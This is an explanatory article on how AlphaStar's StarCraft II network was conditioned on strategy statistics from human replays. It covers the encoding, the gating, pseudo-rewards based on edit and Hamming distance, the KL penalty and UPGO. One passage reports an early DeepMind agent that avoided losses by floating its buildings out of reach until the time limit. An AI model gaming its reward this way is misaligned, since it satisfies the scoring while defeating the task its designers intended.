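# How AlphaStar's StarCraft II policy was conditioned on strategy statistics from human games

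## StarCraft II, AlphaStar and the idea of a strategy input

DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, developed AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II. In this real-time strategy video game, players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported that AlphaStar had reached the highest league of human players.

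A game-playing neural network normally chooses its actions from the state of the game alone, but during much of AlphaStar's training DeepMind also gave its network a short summary of how one human had played one earlier game. The summary covered the player's opening and the kinds of things the player had built, and DeepMind sometimes rewarded the network for playing the same way. Vinyals and colleagues call this summary a strategy statistic and write it as z. It was meant to preserve a wide range of human strategies in the network while it trained against other programs.

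### How a game of StarCraft II unfolds

Competitive StarCraft II is usually played one against one, and each player picks one of three races. The Terrans are humans of the future, the Zerg are an insect-like swarm, and the Protoss are a technologically advanced alien people. Protoss units are expensive and strong, according to the *Protoss* page of Liquipedia, an encyclopedia that players maintain. The races differ so much that professionals tend to specialise in one.

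Both players begin with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather the minerals and gas needed for more workers, buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games between ranked players last about 11 minutes on average, according to *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of learning from recorded games.

Much of the strategy is deciding how to split money between economy and army. A worker repays its cost over the rest of the game but is nearly useless in a fight. A player who spends early money on workers and a second base (players call this expanding) will be rich later but is weak at first. A player who spends it on an early attack, called a rush, has little to fall back on if the attack fails.

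Fog hides enemy movements outside the sight range of a player's own units and buildings, so players send units to find out what the opponent is doing, which they call scouting. Scouting gives indirect evidence of the opponent's plans. For example, Liquipedia's *Scouting* advises players to read two early gas buildings as a sign that advanced technology is coming, and no gas building as a sign of an early second base.

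In Blizzard's *Game Guide*, published by the game's maker, a build order is the order in which a player trains units and constructs buildings. Nebu, in *Game Guide*, a strategy article on the same site, describes a Protoss example that aims at void rays, which are flying warships:

1. a pylon, the power source that other Protoss buildings must stand near;
2. a gateway, which trains ground soldiers such as the zealot;
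3. an assimilator, which collects gas;
4. a second pylon;
5. a cybernetics core, which unlocks the stalker (a ground unit that can shoot at aircraft) and the stargate;
6. two stargates, the shipyards for aircraft, with a stalker or a few zealots as a guard;
7. void rays.

Two of these ships then fly in to kill the opponent's workers while the small ground force distracts the defenders at the front of the base.

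Nebu wrote for an older version of the game, but the chain of requirements still holds and takes time to complete. One build order on Spawning Tool, a site where players upload their openings, starts the stargate 2 minutes 52 seconds into the game and the first void ray at 3:57. Another reaches the void ray at 3:00.

The first five steps commit the player to very little, since a ground army of stalkers needs the same buildings. The commitment comes with the stargates. Money spent on two stargates can't go into gateways and soldiers, and the stargates are worth nothing until they produce void rays that do some damage. If the opponent scouts the stargates in time, the answers are cheap and well known: marines for a Terran, hydralisks for a Zerg, stalkers for another Protoss. Other openings also have a point where the player commits. In a cannon rush, the player sneaks a worker into the enemy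 base and builds gun towers there, which first requires a building called a forge. A player-written *guide to cannon rushing* on the forum TL.net treats the finished forge as the point of no return, because the player is then behind in technology even if no cannon ever goes up.

Every strategy has counters, so no single one is best, much as in rock-paper-scissors. A strong player must be able to execute several strategies well.

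### Policies, imitation and reinforcement

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every action an agent could take, given what it has seen so far. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable parameters. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when the agent will next observe the game, which gives roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. A value function estimates how the game will turn out from the current position. AlphaStar scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so a value close to +1 means that the agent is probably winning.

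Imitation learning, also called supervised learning, trains the policy on recorded human games. The network predicts the human's next action from the current situation, and training adjusts its parameters to bring the prediction closer to the action the human took.

Reinforcement learning does not need human examples. The agent plays and receives a reward, and training makes actions more probable if they led to a better result than the value function had estimated, and less probable if they led to a worse one. AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the game, which came only after thousands of actions.

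Reinforcement learning alone had already failed at this game. In *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to researchers, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained agents from scratch against the easiest built-in opponent, and none won a game. When the reward was the final result, the most successful agent learned to avoid defeat by lifting its Terran buildings off the ground and moving them out of range until the 30-minute limit. When the reward was the game's running score, most agents left their first workers mining and built nothing more. The results show how little an agent learns from a win-or-lose reward when it never comes near a win, but not that learning from scratch is impossible, since these were simple networks with far less training than AlphaStar later had.

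### Two systems called AlphaStar

DeepMind used the name AlphaStar for two systems. The first beat two professional players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January in the post *AlphaStar* (2019). This preliminary agent played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, so TLO, a Zerg specialist, was not playing his usual race. The agent could observe all the visible units on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera, and it faced looser limits on how often it could act. MaNa later won an exhibition game against a prototype that had to use a camera and had trained for seven days.

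The *Nature* paper describes the second system, including its strategy statistic. This system played all three races, used a camera, and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post under the same name, dated 30 October, a single network per race also had to learn many strategies, a difference that matters more for the strategy input. The January system got its variety from many networks. DeepMind trained a pool of agents with differing objectives, such as an incentive to build more of one unit, and sampled the agents for the matches from the best mixture in that pool.

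Vinyals and colleagues first trained the second system to imitate humans. They used 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings to train one network for each race to predict the players' actions. They then refined each network on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. The resulting supervised policy could build every unit in the game, and it beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 96% of the time in Protoss against Protoss.

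DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to train the agents in what it calls a league, a growing pool of agents and frozen copies of agents that play one another. Twelve agents, all starting from the supervised policy, trained in parallel for 44 days. Three were main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every player in the league. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole so that the main agents would have to fix them. By the end, the league held almost 900 players. Throughout training, a penalty discouraged each agent from drifting too far from the supervised policy's action probabilities.

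### Elo and MMR

Two rating scales measure how well these agents play. Both give each player a number based on their results, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts who will win.

Games between programs are rated on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Vinyals and colleagues give the chance that a player rated r₁ beats a player rated r₂ as 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)/400)), so a player with a 100-point lead wins about 56% of games and one with a 400-point lead about 73%. They also give an approximation based on the normal distribution, which yields 60% and 84% for the same leads, so an Elo difference is better read as a rough guide than as an exact win rate. The zero point is also arbitrary. For ratings within the league, zero is the built-in Elite opponent. For the experiments in which DeepMind removed one component of AlphaStar at a time, zero is a program that never acts,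 and the Elite opponent is rated 603, so ratings from the two sets cannot be compared directly.

Match Making Rating (MMR) is Blizzard's scale for rating players on its online service, Battle.net. It runs from about 0 to 7,000. The 971,000 games came from players above 3,500 and the 16,000 from players above 6,200. A lead of 568 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games. AlphaStar's MMR comes from games against humans on Battle.net, while its Elo ratings come from games against other programs, and a gain on one scale does not necessarily carry over to the other.

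### Why random exploration fails, and what z adds

A league supplies varied opponents, but an agent still has to come up with its own plans. Reinforcement learning finds new behaviour mostly by accident, because the policy acts partly at random and training reinforces whatever happens to work. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to build ground units and handle them well in a fight. Any game in which it builds aircraft and uses them naively will go worse than usual.

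The void ray opening illustrates the difficulty. A policy that favours stalkers will occasionally build a stargate by chance. To benefit from it, the policy must also make enough void rays, hold off attacks with a smaller army than it is used to, and then control the void rays well, which according to Nebu includes keeping their beams charged and concentrating fire on workers. AlphaStar observed the game about once every 370 milliseconds on average. At that pace, it makes roughly 500 to 640 decisions in the three to four minutes before the first void ray begins construction, and more during the fighting that follows. A policy that departs from its usual play at random will almost always return to it at some point in this sequence and lose. Training then makes the policy build stargates even less often, although it lost because of how it played after building one.

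Starting from human play reduces the problem but does not remove it. The supervised policy can already make void rays, but some strategies are easier to improve than others, and according to DeepMind, plain reinforcement learning would concentrate on the easier ones. The agent then practices the other strategies less, so they appear weaker and weaker until it stops using them.

The strategy statistic changes what the policy depends on. An ordinary policy is π(a | s), the probability of action a given s, where s is everything the agent has observed and done since the start of the game. AlphaStar's policy is π(a | s, z), which also depends on z, a summary of some human's game. For example, when the cybernetics core is finished, an ordinary policy has one set of odds for what comes next, and if stalkers have been winning, the odds favour stalkers. With z, the odds also depend on which human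 game the summary comes from. If that player went for void rays, a stargate becomes likely, and the same z continues to favour matching choices for the rest of the game. The most important random choice therefore happens once, when z is drawn at the start, instead of being spread over hundreds of separate decisions, and each z comes from a plan that a human carried out.

The value function also receives z, so training compares the result of each game with how games under that z usually go. When z includes void rays, the network therefore learns less from a loss about whether to build them and more about how to use them.

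The formula does not force the network to follow z. If stalkers win more often whatever the summary contains, reinforcement learning can train the network to ignore it, so DeepMind added a separate reward, the pseudo-reward, for matching z in a share of the training games. Following z can also make the network play worse, because the human behind it was playing a different opponent, and z holds no information about the marines a scout has just seen in the current game. DeepMind therefore needed a network that could play without a summary too. It set z to zero for a tenth of the imitation training and left some reinforcement learning games free of any prescribed strategy. The network run without a summary is the unconditional policy, and this version played against people on Battle.net.

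## What the strategy statistic records and how the network reads it

Every strategy statistic comes from the replay of a human game. A replay is a file that records both players' commands, which StarCraft II can run again to reproduce the match. David Choi, who helped build AlphaStar at DeepMind, explains in a 2020 master's thesis that the team also used these replays to generate what each player saw and did at every step, for imitation learning.

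### From a replay to a statistic

Vinyals and colleagues extract a strategy statistic for each player in a replay, so one replay yields two. Each statistic has two parts. The build order lists the first 20 buildings and units that the player constructed, in sequence. The cumulative statistics record which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game. Effects include spells such as psionic storm, which damages every unit in an area for a few seconds. Upgrades are research that permanently improves units, for example by giving them stronger armour.

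The build order covers only the start of a game, and in most games its 20 slots probably run out before the halfway point. Only the cumulative statistics record what the player does after that.

It is uncertain exactly how far the build order reaches, because it may include workers, which are units and which the definition does not exempt. A player starts with a dozen workers and trains more almost continuously during the opening. If every new worker takes one of the 20 slots and the player trains two workers for each other item, only six or seven slots remain for everything else. In Nebu's void ray opening, that is just enough to reach the stargates, and the void rays would appear only in the cumulative statistics. If workers do not count, the 20 slots reach well past the first void rays.

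It is also unclear whether the statistic included positions on the map. The definition in the *Nature* paper mentions constructions and their order, but not where the player put them. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent that the Chinese company Tencent built on AlphaStar's methods. The paper describes a statistic, taken from a replay, that contains the 20-item build order, the map coordinates of each item, and a list of which units appeared. It credits the whole statistic to AlphaStar, so DeepMind's version may have included coordinates too. Whether it did matters for some strategies, such as the cannon rush.

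### A void ray opening in numbers

A neural network takes numbers as input, so the build order has to become an array. The usual method gives each slot a row and each possible item a column, and puts a 1 where the row meets the item's column and a 0 everywhere else. Here is the start of a game that follows Nebu's opening, without workers:

| Slot | Pylon | Gateway | Assimilator | Cybernetics core | Stargate | Stalker | Void ray |
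|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A full array has ten more rows for whatever the player built next, perhaps a second base, a third pylon and more void rays. It also has a column for every other building and unit the player could have made.

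The cumulative statistics fit in one row, with an entry for each thing that can appear in a game. Vinyals and colleagues track 17 Protoss units, not counting workers, in their analysis of the league. If this player made only stalkers and void rays besides workers, those two entries are 1 and the other 15 are 0. The entries for the pylon, gateway, assimilator, cybernetics core and stargate are also 1, and other entries record the player's research and spells. The 17 unit entries alone allow 131,072 combinations.

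In Han and colleagues' agent, which plays only Zerg, the build order is an array of 20 rows by 62 columns, the coordinates take 20 rows by 18 columns, and the record of what appeared is a list of 80 numbers. Eighteen columns would fit two map coordinates in binary, with nine digits each, though other encodings are possible. The whole statistic comes to 1,680 numbers, most of them zero, and stays the same throughout the game. The same agent's description of the units on the map changes at every step and can hold 600 units with 369 attributes each, or more than 221,000 numbers.

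### What the encoding leaves out

The strategy statistic records the steps of a build order without the numbers that human players write beside them. Liquipedia's *Build order*, an article about the original StarCraft, defines a build order as an early strategy that aims to optimise economy and timing. In its notation for Zerg openings, each building comes with the number of units the player will have when the money for that building becomes available. These numbers work as a clock, so a player who reaches a step too late knows that something has gone wrong. The two void ray openings on Spawning Tool reach their first void ray almost a minute apart. If both players built the same things in the same order, the two openings would have the same build order in z, although a void ray that arrives a minute earlier may meet no defence.

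The statistic records quantities only in the opening, where two stargates take two slots, so the network can count them. After slot 20, it records only presence or absence, and one void ray counts the same as fifteen. If a Protoss player fights for 20 minutes with stalkers and makes a single observer, a small scouting unit, the statistic has a 1 for each. It also doesn't record order after slot 20, so a fleet of carriers that decided the game in the seventh minute looks the same as one carrier that the player started just before losing.

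The strategy statistic doesn't record tactics. In the thesis, Choi describes a Terran strategy that uses banshees, aircraft that harass an opponent who lacks the right defences. The player has to scout the opponent, construct the buildings required for the banshee, build it, research the upgrade that makes it invisible, and then position it, retreat, cloak and uncloak at the right moments. According to Choi, carrying out the plan with any one component missing is worse than never trying it. The statistic would include the buildings, the banshee and the cloaking upgrade, but not the scouting, the flight path or the retreats. An agent can therefore match the statistic perfectly and still leave out components that the plan needs.

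The statistic also has no rules of the form "if the opponent does X, do Y". A good player knows many such rules, but the replay shows only the branch the player took, and z stores only what that branch produced. Suppose a Protoss player saw a Zerg opponent preparing flying units and added phoenixes, which are fast anti-air fighters. The statistic has a 1 for phoenixes but doesn't record why the player built them. An agent that receives this statistic is still instructed to build phoenixes against an opponent with no aircraft, which becomes a serious problem when it plays people. The statistic also omits the result of the human's game, so z doesn't distinguish winning plans from losing ones.

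A coarse summary is useful because the agent has to follow the plan against an opponent who acts differently from the human's opponent, so it could not match an exact record of times, numbers and movements. A short list of items is also easy to compare with what the agent has built, which the pseudo-reward requires. Because the summary leaves timing and control open, reinforcement learning can improve them without departing from the plan. Vinyals and colleagues say that the idea of conditioning on such a variable is general, but that choosing these particular statistics required domain knowledge.

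### Two games with one statistic

Two hypothetical Protoss players both follow the opening in the table and continue with the same items through slot 20. The first attacks immediately with two void rays, kills most of the opponent's workers and wins in the sixth minute. The second keeps the two void rays home to defend, builds up to fifteen, attacks in the eighteenth minute and loses. Both games produce the same build order and cumulative statistics if the players make the same types of units, buildings and upgrades and, when the statistic includes coordinates, put their buildings in the same places. An agent that receives this z could attack early or late, with two void rays or fifteen, and follow it equally well.

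Exact matches like this are probably rare among real games, because so many sequences of 20 items are possible. Most training games will have a statistic that the network meets nowhere else, so it has to learn what similar statistics have in common. Confusion over positions is more common. A cautious player may build the same forge and gun towers as a cannon rusher, but to protect their own second base. Unless the statistic includes coordinates, the two openings look much alike, and the network can only go by which use was more common among the humans it imitated. DeepMind did use a hand-picked z for a cannon rush when it trained its fixed-strategy agents, so either the statistic included positions or the rest of the input, together with habits learned from human games, was enough to put the towers in the right place.

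### The path through the network

Choi notes that the strategy statistic z could formally count as part of the first observation of the game. An agent given z is then an ordinary agent whose first observation includes a rough plan. In practice, AlphaStar receives z at every step, together with the current observation, its previous action and its memory of the game so far, so it does not have to keep the plan in memory.

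The network handles its input in three parts, each with its own encoder, which turns raw input into a vector of numbers. According to Yekun's notes on the architecture, *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (2019), the entity encoder processes the list of units and buildings, the spatial encoder processes the map, and the scalar encoder processes the rest, such as the player's resources, game statistics and the build order.

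The scalar encoder compresses the 20 rows of the build order into one short vector. AlphaStar used a transformer for this, which lets every item in a list influence how the network represents every other item. Han and colleagues replaced it with an LSTM, which reads the items one at a time and carries a memory forward. They reasoned that sequence matters more for a build order than for a list of units, and the LSTM did slightly better in their imitation learning tests. Both methods keep the order of the items, which matters more than the choice between them.

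The scalar encoder has two outputs. The scalar embedding joins the outputs of the other two encoders and enters the core, an LSTM with three layers of 384 units that keeps track of the game. The scalar context, a selection of the scalar features, skips the core and goes straight to the part of the network that chooses among several hundred action types, such as moving a unit or training a worker. The context very probably includes the strategy statistic, since that input bears most directly on what to build next.

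*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same arrangement in a small reimplementation based on DeepMind's paper and pseudocode. The encoder passes each scalar feature through its own small layer and adds the result to a scalar list or a context list, and each list then becomes one vector. The reimplementation is good evidence for how the parts connect, but not for how well they work, because the paper reports that the final performance of its training was not ideal.

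The context acts on the choice of action through a gate. Write x for the vector that the network has computed from the core's output, and c for the scalar context. A gated linear unit computes

scores = W (x ⊙ σ(Vc)),

where V and W are matrices that training adjusts, σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of x therefore passes through in full, in part or hardly at all, depending on c. The network then turns the scores, one for each action type, into probabilities.

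Suppose one entry of x is high whenever the player has the resources and technology to build a stargate. If the statistic contains void rays, the gate for that entry can stay open, which raises the score for building a stargate. The gate can close if the statistic contains only ground units, so the same position on the map gives a low score. This example is simplified, since a single entry in a trained network rarely has such a clear meaning. The formula makes it possible for the network to learn to use z this way, but whether it does depends on training.

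A direct route helps because the main path is long. In AlphaStar, the core's output passes through 16 more blocks of layers before the gate, and information about the plan could easily be lost along the way among everything else the network processes. Han and colleagues kept the gate at this point even after cutting their network to 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million, and removing most of the other connections of this kind.

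After the network chooses an action type, it chooses how long to wait before the next observation, whether to queue the command, which units should carry it out, and where, in that order. Each choice depends on the earlier ones. The vector that carries the earlier choices forward also passes through a gate controlled by the scalar context, so z can influence where a building goes as well as which building it is. Its effect on location is less direct because the network that picks the location does not receive the scalar context itself.

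The statistic z does not mark the current step in the build order. It contains the whole list from the start, so the network has to use its own units on the map and its memory of the game to work out which items it has already built and which comes next. This is harder if the agent loses a gateway to an early attack, because the list still has one gateway in slot 2 and no instruction about rebuilding it.

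AlphaStar has one value function for the result of the game and separate ones for the pseudo-rewards, and all of them receive z. Suppose games under a certain z have an average result of −0.4, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, while the average over all games is 0. A value function without z would predict 0, so a loss would be 1 worse than expected and a win 1 better. With z it predicts −0.4, so a loss is only 0.6 worse than expected and a win is 1.4 better. Training therefore reinforces the actions that lead to a win under this z more strongly.

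DeepMind also gave the opponent's observations to the value functions. Han and colleagues instead gave their value network a short summary of the opponent, including resources, technology, unit counts and an embedding of what they call the opponent's immediate z-stat. This appears to be the opponent's actual construction so far, in the same format as z. Neither system's policy receives this opponent information, and neither system needs its value functions after training, so z can affect play during a match only through the policy.

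### Training one network to play with and without z

The network first learned to use z during imitation learning, before it received any reward for following it. Its input included the z of the game whose actions it had to predict. Since z summarises the whole game, it gave the network information about the future. In the first minute, for example, z already has a 1 for units that the player will make in the tenth. Leaking the answer into the input like this would be a mistake in most prediction tasks, but it is useful here because the network can lower its error by learning which actions go with which plans.

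As an invented example, suppose a fifth of human players who have just finished a cybernetics core build a stargate next. Without z, the network's best prediction for a stargate is a probability of 0.2. The training error for an action is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave it, so the error when the human builds a stargate is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If z has a stargate in the next slot, a network that uses it might raise the probability to 0.9, which reduces the error to 0.11. Training on many such cases pushes the network towards using z.

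The incentive applies to only a small share of actions, though. Most of what a player does is move, attack and send workers to minerals, and the statistic helps little in predicting those actions. Han and colleagues reduced the share of the most common commands in their imitation learning data and raised the share of rare ones (less than once per game on average) by up to ten times. This lifted their agent's win rate against the built-in Elite opponent from 68% to 85%. They did not test how the change affected the use of z, but many of the rare commands must be decisions about what to build or research, the kind of decision z records.

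The tenth of the imitation training with z at zero taught the network to play without a plan. Every real game contains some construction, so an input of zeros cannot belong to any human plan, and the network can learn to treat it as a sign that there is none. It then has to predict the next action from the situation alone. The best it can do is an average over the plans that humans in this situation might have had:

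π(a | s, 0) ≈ Σ p(z | s) π(a | s, z),

where the sum runs over the possible statistics z, and p(z | s) is the share of human games with that statistic among all the games that reached situation s. In the example, a fifth of the games have a stargate next. Suppose the network gives the stargate a probability of 0.9 when z contains it in the next slot and 0.025 otherwise. The average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.2, the same as the share of humans who build it.

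This is how one set of weights came to hold two policies. The conditional policy plays a particular plan, and the unconditional policy plays a mixture of human plans in roughly the proportions humans chose them. Within a single game, the unconditional policy still tends to settle into one plan. If it happens to build a stargate, the stargate becomes part of the situation s, and void rays are a likely next step in human games with a stargate. Its early choices then guide its later ones as z does in the conditional policy, except that z sets the plan from the start.

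The agents also act a little less randomly than the humans they imitate. Yekun notes that AlphaStar chooses its action type with a temperature of 0.8, which sharpens the probabilities. If a stargate had a 20% chance and a single alternative had 80%, this would cut the stargate to about 15%. Rare plans therefore become rarer in unconditional play, while a conditional policy that gives the stargate 90% builds it slightly more often than that.

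If DeepMind had never set the strategy statistic z to zero in training, the network's behaviour on zeros would have been unpredictable, because it had never been trained on them. Two separate networks would have avoided this problem, but each would have had to learn on its own how to mine, fight and place buildings. With a shared network, what it learns about fighting in games with z also helps it in games without z.

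### Fine-tuning on strong players' wins

The second stage of imitation used the 16,000 games that very strong players had won, less than 2% of the full set. In Protoss against Protoss, it raised the win rate against the Elite opponent from 87% to 96%.

On Battle.net, the fine-tuned networks reached 3,947 MMR for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg using the unconditional policy. The average of 3,699 placed them above 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the weakest players in the fine-tuning set. By Blizzard's formula, a player that far behind has practically no chance of winning a game. The networks copied what strong players do but could not do it as well, and the same is true of the conditional policy. A z from a professional's game may describe an excellent plan, but the supervised network will carry it out like an ordinary player.

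Choosing only wins also changes which plans the network imitates. This set includes a risky rush only when it worked, so the unconditional policy may attempt it more often than its real success rate justifies. Plans that strong players rarely win with become less common. Vinyals and colleagues report that the fine-tuned networks' play still varied from game to game, and unit counts from repeated games of the Protoss network against itself support this. But the counts measure only variety in what the network builds, which can come from the unconditional policy's chance choices without z.

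### TStarBot-X with z at zero and with 174 human statistics

Han and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using a supervised network. They trained one on 309,571 Zerg against Zerg games in which at least one player was rated above 3,500. After 43 hours they picked the version that did best against the Elite opponent and fine-tuned it on 1,500 games in which at least one player was rated above 6,200. The resulting agent beat the Elite opponent in 90% of games, both with z at zero and with z drawn from a collection of 174 human statistics.

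Statistics from other people's games did not weaken the agent on average against this opponent, though they could easily have done so by forcing it into plans that did not suit the game it was playing. The agent also played competently without a plan, when the statistic input was set to zero, and DeepMind's Battle.net ratings suggest the same.

But the Elite opponent is a weak test. DeepMind's supervised Protoss network beat it almost every time while ranking well below the best humans, so almost any sensible plan, carried out steadily, may be enough. An average win rate can also hide bad plans. If the agent always won with 157 of the 174 statistics and always lost with the other 17, it would still win about 90% of its games. Zerg against Zerg makes the test narrower, since Han and colleagues say this match-up leaves less room for novel strategies.

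The equal win rates are even weaker evidence of whether the agent followed the statistics. A network that ignored z would play the same way in both conditions and win equally often. A network that followed every statistic would also win equally often, provided that most human openings are good enough to beat the Elite opponent. Distinguishing the two would require giving the agent each of the 174 statistics in turn and comparing the build order it received with the one it carried out.

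## Rewards for following the strategy, and what they added to playing strength

In imitation learning, using z helps the agent predict human actions. Reinforcement learning has no human actions to predict, so pseudo-rewards for matching z give the agent a new incentive to use it. The training objective combines these pseudo-rewards with three other terms.

Written as a loss, a number that training pushes down, the objective has roughly this form:

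loss = L_result + Σ mᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ + α · KL − β · H

L_result trains the agent to win. Each Lᵢ trains it to match one aspect of the strategy statistic, with a weight wᵢ and a switch mᵢ that is 1 in games where that pseudo-reward is active and 0 otherwise. KL measures how far the current policy has moved from the supervised policy. H is the entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. α and β are the weights on these last two terms.

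### The result of the game

The reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss arrives only when the game ends. Many reinforcement learning systems apply a discount, which multiplies a reward by a number slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Vinyals and colleagues left it out so that the reward would reflect the true goal of winning.

AlphaStar's reward for winning is not discounted over time, so a void ray fleet that wins in the fifteenth minute earns as much as a cannon rush that wins in the fourth. AlphaStar makes about 1,600 decisions in a ten-minute game. With a discount of 0.999 per decision, a win after ten minutes would be worth 0.20 at the start of the game, and a win after five minutes would be worth 0.44. An agent trained this way would prefer rushes to slow economic plans even if both won equally often, and it would try to postpone defeats it could not avoid.

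The drawback is that one number at the end has to teach the agent about 1,600 decisions. A bad fight can turn a well-played game into a loss, and an ordinary update would then make every earlier decision less likely, including the decision to build stargates. DeepMind therefore added a second learning rule, the upgoing policy update or UPGO. It replaces the final result with a return G that it calculates backwards from the end of the game:

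- G at step t = r + G at step t+1, if the agent's next action was at least as good as the value function expected;
- G at step t = r + V at step t+1, if the next action was worse than expected.

Here r is the reward at step t, which is 0 until the game ends, and V is the value function's estimate given the situation and z.

Suppose the value function gives 0.1 when the agent starts a stargate, 0.5 when the first void ray appears and 0.6 when the void rays reach the enemy's workers. The agent then flies them into a group of marines, the estimate drops to −0.8, and the game ends in a loss, which is worth −1. Based on the final result, the stargate was 1.1 worse than expected. UPGO instead uses the estimate of 0.6 from just before the blunder, so the stargate counts as 0.5 better than expected. UPGO therefore helps with the same difficulty that motivated z. Conditioning on z makes the agent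 try unfamiliar plans, and UPGO keeps later mistakes from counting against a plan's good early steps.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the learning rules by training agents against ten fixed Protoss opponents. Agents trained with the basic rule, V-trace, won 49% of games. V-trace gives less weight to actions that the current policy has become less likely to take. An improved way of training the value function, TD(λ), raised the win rate to 73%, and UPGO raised it to 82%. When the value function could not see the opponent's side of the game, the win rate was 22%.

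### The penalty for leaving human play

The penalty for drifting from the supervised policy uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the same actions, it is

KL = Σ p ln(p / q),

which is zero when they agree and grows as they separate. In the usual version of this technique, p is the fixed policy, here the supervised one, and q is the policy in training.

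In the earlier example, the supervised policy builds a stargate next with probability 0.2 once the cybernetics core is finished. If stalkers keep winning and reinforcement learning cuts that probability to 0.02, the divergence at this decision is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.98), or about 0.30. At 0.001 it is about 0.88, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore allows stargates to become rare but discourages the agent from abandoning them, and a plan the agent still tries occasionally can become common again if it starts to win.

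The penalty may also push the agent to follow z. The supervised policy was also conditioned on z, so if DeepMind gave it the same z when computing the penalty, it would favour building a stargate whenever z contained one. An agent that ignored z would then be penalised at every such decision, even in games without a pseudo-reward. Vinyals and colleagues do not specify which version of the supervised policy the penalty used.

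Entropy is −Σ p ln p over the policy's probabilities. For a choice between two actions, it is 0.69 at even odds and 0.06 at 99 to 1. The objective subtracts entropy from the loss, so the agent gets a small benefit from spreading probability across actions, which discourages it from settling on one action after a few lucky games. The term is standard in this kind of training and is not specific to strategy.

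### Two ways of measuring the distance from a plan

The pseudo-rewards compare what the agent has built with what z contains. DeepMind used a different distance for each part of the statistic.

AlphaStar used edit distance for the build order, which is the smallest number of changes that turn one sequence into another. In its standard form, a change inserts, deletes or replaces one item. Suppose z has a gateway followed by an assimilator, and the agent builds the assimilator first. The distance is 2, because no single change fixes the order, but it can be fixed by replacing both items or by deleting the gateway and reinserting it on the other side of the assimilator.

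A computer finds the smallest number by filling in a table. Each cell holds the distance between the beginning of one sequence and the beginning of the other:

| | Agent: nothing yet | Agent: assimilator | Agent: assimilator, gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| z: nothing yet | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| z: gateway | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z: gateway, assimilator | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each cell is the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1, the cell to the left plus 1, and the cell diagonally up and left plus 1 if the two newest items differ. The bottom right cell is the answer.

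Edit distance suits build orders because it stays small when an extra item shifts the rest of the list. Suppose z begins with pylon, gateway, assimilator, pylon, cybernetics core, stargate, stargate, stalker, and the agent trains one extra zealot after the gateway but otherwise follows the list. Its first eight items are then pylon, gateway, zealot, assimilator, pylon, cybernetics core, stargate, stargate. Comparing the lists slot by slot gives five mismatches, but the edit distance is only 2, because removing the zealot and adding the stalker it pushed out of the first eight items makes the lists match.

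The distance does not account for how much each item matters, though. An agent that swaps its gateway and assimilator is 2 away from z and can still carry out the whole plan. An agent that builds two gateways in place of the two stargates is also 2 away after seven items, although it has given up the void rays. Its distance grows further only when the void rays fail to appear. An agent can therefore earn much of this reward without carrying out the main part of the plan.

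For the cumulative statistics DeepMind used Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ:

| | Zealot | Stalker | Observer | Phoenix | Void ray | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Hamming distance here is 3, because the agent made zealots and an observer that the human never made and did not make the void rays. Each added or omitted unit type increases the distance by 1. If the opponent attacks with invisible units, the agent needs a detector such as the observer, but building one increases the distance if the human whose game supplied z never did. Rewarding a small distance therefore encourages the agent to follow a plan but also discourages sensible reactions.

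### When the agent receives the reward

Vinyals and colleagues give the two distances but don't say when the agent receives the reward. Liu (2021), lead author of the mini-AlphaStar reimplementation, describes a procedure in the critique *Rethinking of AlphaStar*. Before each game, the system picks a human replay with the same race and map. The replay then advances alongside the agent's game, and at every step the system compares what the agent has built so far with what the human had built by then and turns the difference into a negative reward.

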